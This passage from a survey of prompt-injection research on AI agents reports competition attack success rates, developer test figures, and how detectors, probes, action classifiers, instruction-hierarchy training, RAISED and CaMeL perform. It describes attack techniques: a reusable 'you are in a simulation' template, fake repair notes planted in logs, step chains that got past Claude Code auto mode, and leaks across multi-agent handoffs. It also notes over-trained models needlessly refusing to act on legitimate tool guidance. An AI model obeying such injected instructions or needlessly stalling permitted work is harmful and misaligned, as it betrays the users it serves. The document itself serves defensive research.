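Unlike INFUSE, which uses fixed attacks, the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues let contestants keep rewording theirs. Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for purposes such as shopping or healthcare, 15 coding agents that ran commands and edited code, and 8 agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation and had one place for the contestant's text.

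In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests to count as successful. Code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid the attack and met any other conditions. The reply had to score above 7 on each.

The results cover 37 scenarios, because the researchers left out four from a trial round. Injections succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The success rate was 4.8% against Kimi K2 and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts.

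| Setting | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use (screen and mouse) | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Coding agents were the hardest to attack, perhaps because the prepared conversations came from real coding tools and resembled material that developers use in safety training. The order varied by model. Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when operating a screen, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate in that setting was 16.2%.

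These rates use all attempts as the denominator. Contestants chose which attacks to submit for judging and submitted only about a quarter of them. As a share of submissions, the overall success rate would be 12.8% instead of 3.2%. Both figures are valid, but the lower one includes a lot of experimental attempts.

INFUSE's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, but in the competition GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in only about 1% to 3% of attempts, before the test for concealment. Differences in the setups could explain the gap: INFUSE's attacks include minor changes that look like routine maintenance, while the competition turned off GPT-5's extended reasoning and used a different harness. The two figures can't be combined into one estimate of how vulnerable GPT-5 is.

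Dziemian and colleagues also retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, but attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

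According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, has repeated it several times in 2026 and added a three-week contest against commercial agent harnesses. That contest should give a better idea of how products perform than the prepared conversations can.

### Developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. The cards cover newer models than the studies above, but each developer uses its own attacks and way of counting.

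Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

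Zero successes in 200 attempts is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a success rate of 1.5% would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

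OpenAI's models resist direct injection much better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna, respectively. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues built partly because OpenAI's latest models scored so well on common robustness tests that the tests were no longer very informative.

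In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times the rate for direct attacks. The indirect rate is a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's if the tests were the same, and it is the relevant rate for agents that read logs and repositories.

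These rates come from older models and may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. They are also rates per attempt in a company's own tests and don't give the probability that a real system will be breached, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

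1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Independence means that one attempt's result doesn't change the chances of the next. This table applies the formula to two of the rates above, treating each as the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

| Attempts | p = 0.41% | p = 2.87% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 33.7% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 99.7% |

For a poisoned log, n is the number of times an agent reads the text. The attacker may need to send it only once if many agents read it, or hundreds of times if hardly any do.

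Real attempts on the same target are rarely independent, so the formula can be far off. Starting from the 17.8% success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.6, it predicts that attackers would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In Anthropic's test without safeguards, they had only just reached that level by the 200th. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on the hard ones added few successes.

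An average success rate of 1% per attempt can lead to very different results when an attacker keeps trying. If every scenario has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 63% of scenarios. If one scenario in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but the attacker can never succeed in more than a tenth of them.

The competition results also suggest that resistance varies between scenarios. Contestants made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario on Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 13 of 37 (35%). Some of the difference is because they didn't spread their attempts evenly, and much of the rest is probably because some scenarios were harder to attack than others.

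In the competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants found templates that they could reuse. If an attacker improves with practice, the success rate averaged over all attempts includes the early failures and can be much lower than the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

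## Detecting injected instructions outside chat

A filter on a chatbot's input looks for text that tries to change how the model behaves, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request for the system prompt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that widely used open-source detectors search for known phrases, run a classifier trained on labeled attacks, or compare the text with stored attacks. These methods work only if attackers write things that honest people rarely write, and what honest people write depends on where the text appears.

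Apart from comments and commit messages, shell commands rarely contain English sentences, so even a polite remark is a useful clue to an injection. English sentences and orders are both normal in a README, because it tells the reader what to install and run.

Agents often have to follow instructions they find in tool outputs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that each include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. The same sentence can be trustworthy in a shop's own interface and suspicious in a customer review. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, had trouble telling helpful instructions from attacks, and agents using them completed almost none of their tasks.

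Filters can also flag text that contains no instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that the filter PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. PIGuard also flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages, many of them full of tables, badges and links. Removing the markup reduced the rate to 5.6%.

### Where a check can sit

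| Place | What the check sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output, before the model reads it | The attacker's text | Attacks worded like ordinary content, and whether the model will obey |
| Proposed action, before the harness runs it | The tool call, often with the user's request | Harm spread over several ordinary steps, and false statements in the final answer |
| Sequence of actions | The calls so far and how they fit together | Damage done before the pattern is clear |

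In the Azure DevOps demonstration, a check on the tool output could have found the hidden comment in the pull request. A check on the agent's actions could have flagged that it was accessing one project's wiki while reviewing another project. A check on the sequence of actions would have detected that the agent read confidential pages and then posted text where an outsider could read it.

### Guard models in INFUSE

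A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues placed two of them, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, between the environment and the agent. The guard checked each piece of untrusted output for attempts to override instructions or inject malicious behavior. If the guard labeled the output "malicious", the agent received a fixed notice instead of the text.

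Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defense, 43.8% with Qwen Guard and 44.0% with Llama Guard, so each guard prevented only about a quarter of the successes. The test used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so all three rates are far higher than they would be on the full benchmark. The drop is approximate because the runs with and without guards didn't cover exactly the same combinations for every model.

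Both guards were designed to judge the safety of chat conversations. Many of INFUSE's attacks look like routine maintenance, so a classifier trained on harmful chat messages is unlikely to flag them.

### A gate for tool results

Munirathinam describes a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate", which the open-source library prompt-shield includes. It works in three steps:

1. The gate intercepts a tool's output before the harness adds it to the context.
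2. Several detectors examine the text and assign any suspected attack to a family, such as data theft.
3. The gate applies the operator's rule for that family or tool. It can block the output, pass it on with a flag, or quote it in a way that marks it as data.

Four research systems published between April and July 2026 do much the same thing, and Munirathinam claims only to have named the pattern.

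Accuracy has been measured only for prompt-shield's detectors, not for the gate as a whole. Text patterns alone caught 85.2% of 2,108 hostile tool responses from InjecAgent, an injection benchmark. Across three benchmarks, they caught about 92% of open attempts to override instructions but only about 37% of subtle injections, which read like ordinary requests.

A larger set of detectors did better on 50 business documents that Munirathinam generated from templates. It caught 22 of 30 injections (73%) and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents (10%). It found every attempt at data theft but only one of six requests for the system prompt. These samples are too small to give precise rates.

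One of the detectors treats an injection as a change of author. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens, measures features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, and looks for a sudden change between neighboring windows. It worked perfectly on documents whose injections were mostly in capitals, but it caught none of the 30 injections in the business documents, where the attacker's sentences had the same tone as the rest. It also skips texts under 100 tokens, and a typical InjecAgent tool response has about 20. The method seems poorly suited to logs too, since even a log with no injection mixes text from programs, programmers and users.

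A second detector matches the word order of known attacks and allows for synonyms from a public list. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced their key words with synonyms that weren't on the list. The full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks in another test, in which the attacker had only shortened the text to get past the style detector. The set wasn't tested there against an attacker trying to get past every detector at once.

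### Detectors trained on tool outputs

Liu compared 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to produce outputs known to be harmless, then planted published attacks in the same data. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last column of the table is for BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

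| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | AgentDojo tasks blocked at default setting | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
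| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which is nearly useless on AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though the latter only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help it detect the attack there. The filters in the LogJack test had the same trouble with text inside logs.

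Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them.

Even good detectors miss many attacks of some kinds. In some BIPIA attacks, the injected instruction is an unrelated but harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, the best detector caught 39% of these attacks, and the others caught at most 20%. Liu also gave two general language models the user's request along with the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something else. These models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small detectors caught.

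All of these attacks had fixed wording, and Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts as in the test. The detection rates are therefore upper bounds.

### Reading the model's activations

A detector can also examine a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random injected input above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

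In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models. Each probe used the activations from just before the model began its reply to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training.

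The probes scored at least 0.99 on two models when another language model kept rewriting the injection until the agent obeyed, though that attacker was trying to fool only the agent, not the probes. The result also shows that a model can follow an injection even when its activations contain clear signs of it.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore separated attacks that worked from attacks that failed. They adapted five methods to two open models and tested them on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs per model. These are the AUROC scores:

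| Method | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a probe trained to separate injected from clean prompts, and J-lens looks for concepts related to attacks. Both were better at detecting attacks that failed than ones that succeeded, perhaps because a blatant injection is easy to detect and also easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, which comes closer to showing a defender whether the attack is working.

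The pattern held on both models, but successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording or length. Dong and colleagues' probe scored 0.836 and 0.683 overall here, well below its results in the original study, though the models and prompts were different. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so an operator can't tell from a score of 0.95 how many attacks a probe would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

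Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, but Dong and colleagues suggest a workaround for closed models. They fed other models' transcripts to the small open model Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations did about as well as probes on each model's own activations. A company could in principle run a small model alongside a closed agent to watch for injections.

### Checking actions

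Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product with checks in several places. A probe scans tool outputs for injections, and a second language model then judges the agent's proposed actions. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, so injected text can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

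The classifier can often work without the missing text. If instructions in a file cause an agent to try to send secret keys to an unknown address, the classifier can block the transfer without access to the file, because the user never asked for the keys to be sent.

A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The real cases also didn't involve injections, so they don't directly measure protection against an attacker.

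In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a genuine result or made it up. The classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, so it wouldn't stop an injection from planting instructions there for a later session.

Munirathinam checks actions differently, by giving the agent fake tools whose names suggest administrator access. No legitimate task requires these tools, so any call to one raises an alarm. Munirathinam reports 100% precision, but from only 20 software tests. An agent that oversteps its task might call a fake tool without any injection, and an attack that needs only ordinary tools would not trigger the alarm.

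### Checking sequences

An action that looks harmless on its own can complete an attack. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a chain of individually reasonable steps got past auto mode in three or four of five runs, although an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had measured an attack success rate of 0.00%.

Anthropic's auto mode uses some information about sequences of actions. When an agent hands work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's full history before the first agent receives the results. Auto mode also stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, which limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying to get around the blocks.

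Munirathinam's "fatigue tracker" applies the same idea to incoming text. An attacker testing a filter often produces a series of inputs that score just below its threshold. The tracker keeps a running average of these near misses for each source and lowers the threshold for any source with too many. In one test with a threshold of 0.7, ten inputs scoring 0.65 passed, and the tracker then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. An input with the same score from another source still passed.

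Making the filter stricter for one source makes sense when that source is a visitor typing into a shell. But when the agent reads a log, text from strangers and honest users may all reach it through one tool. If the tracker treats that tool as the source, a single attacker could make the filter stricter for everyone.

### Why most alarms are false

Injections are rare in most agents' work, so even an accurate detector produces mainly false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, of which 5 contain injections, and its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. The detector raises about 4.5 true alarms (0.9 × 5) and 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,995), so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

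In general, let b be the share of outputs that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With b at 0.05% and d at 90%, the result depends heavily on f:

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 outputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% |

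At a false alarm rate of 1%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are real from 4.3% to 4.8%.

Studies rarely test enough harmless text to establish the rates in the lower rows. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with an actual false alarm rate of 0.9% would also flag none in about 5% of samples that size. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs.

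False alarms also add up within a task. If each harmless output has an independent 1% chance of setting off the detector, an agent that reads 50 of them has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A coding agent can easily read that many in a single turn.

### Blocking, flagging or logging

Blocking a tool output keeps injected text away from the model, but a false alarm removes information the agent may need. An attacker could also add suspicious wording to a request so that the filter drops the log entry recording the break-in.

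Flagging a suspicious output keeps its information available to the agent. Anthropic's probe adds a warning to the output and a reminder of what the user asked for. Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. A warning works only if the model heeds it, and models differ in how well their training has prepared them to resist injected instructions.

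Flagging suspected injections for a person to review is less effective than it sounds. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. hyrax.dev reports a later test in which people caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If only one alarm in 25 is real, people will probably learn to approve prompts even faster.

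For a working agent, it seems best to attach warnings to suspicious text and block dangerous actions. Blocking an action disrupts the work less than blocking an output, because the harness can return the refusal to the agent, which often finds a safer way to continue. People then need to review only the few decisions where a mistake would be serious. Silent logging doesn't stop an attack, but it helps investigators afterwards, and a team can use it to measure a new detector's false alarms before letting the detector block anything.

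A decoy, by contrast, has no honest user whose work needs protecting, and a visible block would reveal that it is a decoy, so HYDRA's detector only writes to the log. False alarms do little harm because the operator can sort them later and compare them with other evidence, such as how fast the visitor typed. An operator who wants to stop visitors from using the model for free can still block them with an ordinary shell error.

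## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Even good detectors miss some injections, so an agent also needs protection against the ones that reach the model. A prompt or extra training can make the model less likely to obey them. The software around the model can also limit what happens if it obeys one.

### Warnings, labels and paraphrasing

The cheapest defense is to tell the model what to ignore. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the same hard part of INFUSE where guard models had prevented only about a quarter of the successes. They tested three changes on five models:

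| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Explicit warning | The prompt puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow nothing else, with a reminder after every tool output | 14.3% |
| Labeled delimiters | Labels show where each output starts and ends and what it is, such as a file, followed by a one-line warning | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | The agent's own model rewrites each output in neutral language before the agent reads it | 41.9% |

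The delimiters cut attack success by 32.5 percentage points and helped every model. Paraphrasing cut it by 16.3 points on average but raised it by 2.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5 14B. One possible reason is that a neutral rewrite keeps the false claim in a repair note and may make it look less suspicious.

The effect on useful work varied by model. The explicit warning raised the share of users' tasks completed by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini, perhaps because they spent fewer turns on the attacker's task. It lowered the share by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. For four of the five models, these defenses ran on only seven of the ten tasks, so small differences mean little.

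Marking outside text may protect one model but not another. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested this defense, called spotlighting, on AgentDojo. It cut attack success from 5.8% to 0.9% on Qwen3.8-27B but raised it from 39.5% to 43.9% on Gemma 4 12B. They also tested prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool output. This reduced Gemma's score from 57% to 33% on a function-calling benchmark with no attacks.

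INFUSE's attacks had fixed wording, and *CARI* (2026) notes that attackers who adapt can get past defenses that seem effective against fixed attacks. Tenet's false Sentry report worked on agents that had been told to ignore untrusted data.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developers, users and tools. Under its 2024 proposal, a model should consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranked ones. Willison explains in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the proposal doesn't train models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text because some are harmless and refusing them makes the product worse.

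This is harder than sorting messages into instructions and data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organization. Depending on the conversation, the same email can be plain information or imply an order to share those details.

A tool can also have real authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes a system that delegates authority to an authenticated permission checker by requiring the assistant to obey it. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision does not have that delegated authority.

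In March 2026, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* introduced a training dataset called IH-Challenge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that a version of GPT-5 Mini trained on it followed the instruction hierarchy more reliably and was much better at resisting instructions in tool outputs. The paper *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

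Some models still rank instructions in tool outputs above the user's. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests this may be because tools are usually right in training data. The result of a Python script, for example, is normally more reliable than the user's guess. A model may learn to trust tools about facts and then wrongly extend that trust to instructions in their outputs.

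### Training without too much distrust

Training against injections can also make a model too cautious with tool outputs. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to change a password, which requires a verification code. The untrained model gets the code through its tools and finishes the job. After training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, despite instructions to finish without help. The training had repeatedly penalized the model for following directions in tool outputs and rarely rewarded it for following legitimate ones.

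RAISED, published in October 2026, is a training method meant to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks with working tools. Many of the tasks can be completed only by acting on useful guidance in a tool output.
2. The same copy solves the tasks, and the software records its probabilities for each next token.
3. The copy then writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without access to the user's request.
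4. A second copy trains on the solutions, sometimes with the injections added. Its target is always the probabilities that the frozen copy produced without them.

The training minimizes the sum, over all positions i in the model's own output, of

D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's next-token probabilities, and pᵢ is those of the copy in training, which may have read an injection. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far pᵢ is from qᵢ and is zero when they are identical. The model therefore learns to behave as if the injection weren't there, while the useful guidance keeps its effect.

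Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the injection.

| Model and benchmark | Training | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, AgentDojo | None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
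| Gemma 4 12B, AgentDyn | None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| | SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| | RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, AgentDyn | None | 25.0% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| | SecAlign++ | 22.2% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| | RAISED | 25.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |

The main gain over SecAlign++ on Gemma is that the model completes more tasks, especially on AgentDyn, which includes helpful third-party instructions. Part of this gain comes from the choice of training tasks. When the researchers stopped steering the frozen copy toward tasks with useful guidance, the share of AgentDyn tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 60.0% to 56.7%.

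A developer who looks only at attack success could easily train too long. Doubling Nemotron's SecAlign++ training cut AgentDojo attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a basic programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

RAISED's results cover only fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that learns to attack a particular model, but in most runs it never had a successful attack to learn from, so they rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness. RAISED also preserves any mistakes the original model makes, and they haven't tested it on the largest models.

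Training models to resist injections also helps in a shell. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a publicly available pair of Llama models trained this way. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% on the 8B model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the 70B model.

OpenAI combines safety training, instruction ranking and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for attacks that work. It still calls robustness "a hard, open problem", and its results for GPT-6 Sol show that some failures remain even after heavy training.

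### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A trained model still reads a stranger's text and then decides what to do next. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes that decision before anything untrusted arrives. It builds on a design by Willison with two language models, one privileged and one quarantined. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

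1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an email address, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
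4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

In the notation used earlier, CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan from S and U alone, and C can only supply values for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee that untrusted data can't add a branch to the plan, though it can influence which existing branch the program takes.

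The tags are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a set of messages and send him the time of a meeting. An injection can't add a second email or change the text of the first, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar program, in which the recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" tag until the sending step. A policy can then block sending anything confidential to that address.

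CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of the benchmark's tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to its strict default policy, which treats all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each one.

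If a policy blocks the last step of a long plan, all the work before it is wasted. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this by checking the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. If it finds one, it sends the privileged model a description of the problem so that the model can repair the plan.

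### One poisoned log

Suppose an engineer asks a CaMeL-style agent to find out why a shop's checkout is failing and email the cause to a colleague. An attacker has sent the shop a request that left a fake repair note in its log, and the note includes a command to run.

The privileged model plans three steps: fetch the recent errors, extract the cause and send the email. The log isn't in its context, so the note can't affect the plan. The interpreter fetches the log and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model then reads the note and, in the worst case, returns the attacker's command as the cause of the failure.

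The command doesn't run on the machine because it is now the value of a variable that no step in the plan runs. The policy allows the email because the engineer chose the recipient and the colleague is allowed to read the log. The colleague could still receive bad advice and follow it. A stricter plan would make the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of causes, which would keep the command out of the email too.

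If the engineer also asks the agent to fix the problem, the plan could offer a few safe repairs, such as restarting the service or returning to the previous release, and choose between them based on the diagnosis. The stranger might then cause an unnecessary restart, but nothing worse. If the plan instead runs whatever command the log recommends, a sensible policy will block the command as untrusted, even when it comes from a genuine repair note.

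### Where the separation fails

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked the second to fetch job applicants' details from a database that contained an injection, then asked the third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Neither of the first two agents changed its plan, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

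Sentry's Seer passed a stranger's words to a coding agent in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this problem by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the values. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The leak was rare in those tests, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected could target it.

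Information can also leak without passing through a tool's arguments. Tallam and Miller give the example of a plan that takes a secret number and repeats a harmless web request that many times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

This design is also hard to apply to a shell, where one line can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's central idea by deriving rules from the user's request and checking every command against them. Attack success didn't measurably change for any of the five models, and the share of users' tasks that GPT-4o mini completed fell from 54.0% to 31.5%. Their version had no interpreter or quarantined model, so the result is weak evidence about full CaMeL, but it suggests that adding a command filter to an existing agent doesn't provide most of the benefit.

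### An auditor that doesn't read the tool outputs

AgentVisor, which Ying and colleagues developed, lets the agent read everything and plan as it goes. A second model audits each proposed tool call. It receives the system instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up history with the names, arguments and short results of earlier calls but, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, no raw tool outputs. The auditor checks three things:

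- whether this assistant should be using the tool at all
- whether the purpose of the call fits the user's request
- whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified

A failed check produces an explanation of what was wrong and what the agent may still do. The agent then proposes one new call based on the cleaned-up history, and the harness runs it without a second audit.

Across the tests, AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered task completion by an average of 1.45%. The strongest indirect attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defense and 0.7% with AgentVisor. When the auditor blocked calls without explaining why, agents under indirect attack completed 13.3% of the users' tasks, compared with 66.7% when they could use the explanation to correct themselves. The audit made ordinary multi-step tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

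AgentVisor gives no guarantee like CaMeL's, because the auditor is a language model that can misjudge a call. The short results in the history might also contain an attacker's claims. A false repair note is probably the hardest case, since running a repair command fits a request to fix an error. The auditor can't detect that a stranger wrote the command if it never reads the log.

### Privileges, networks and sandboxes

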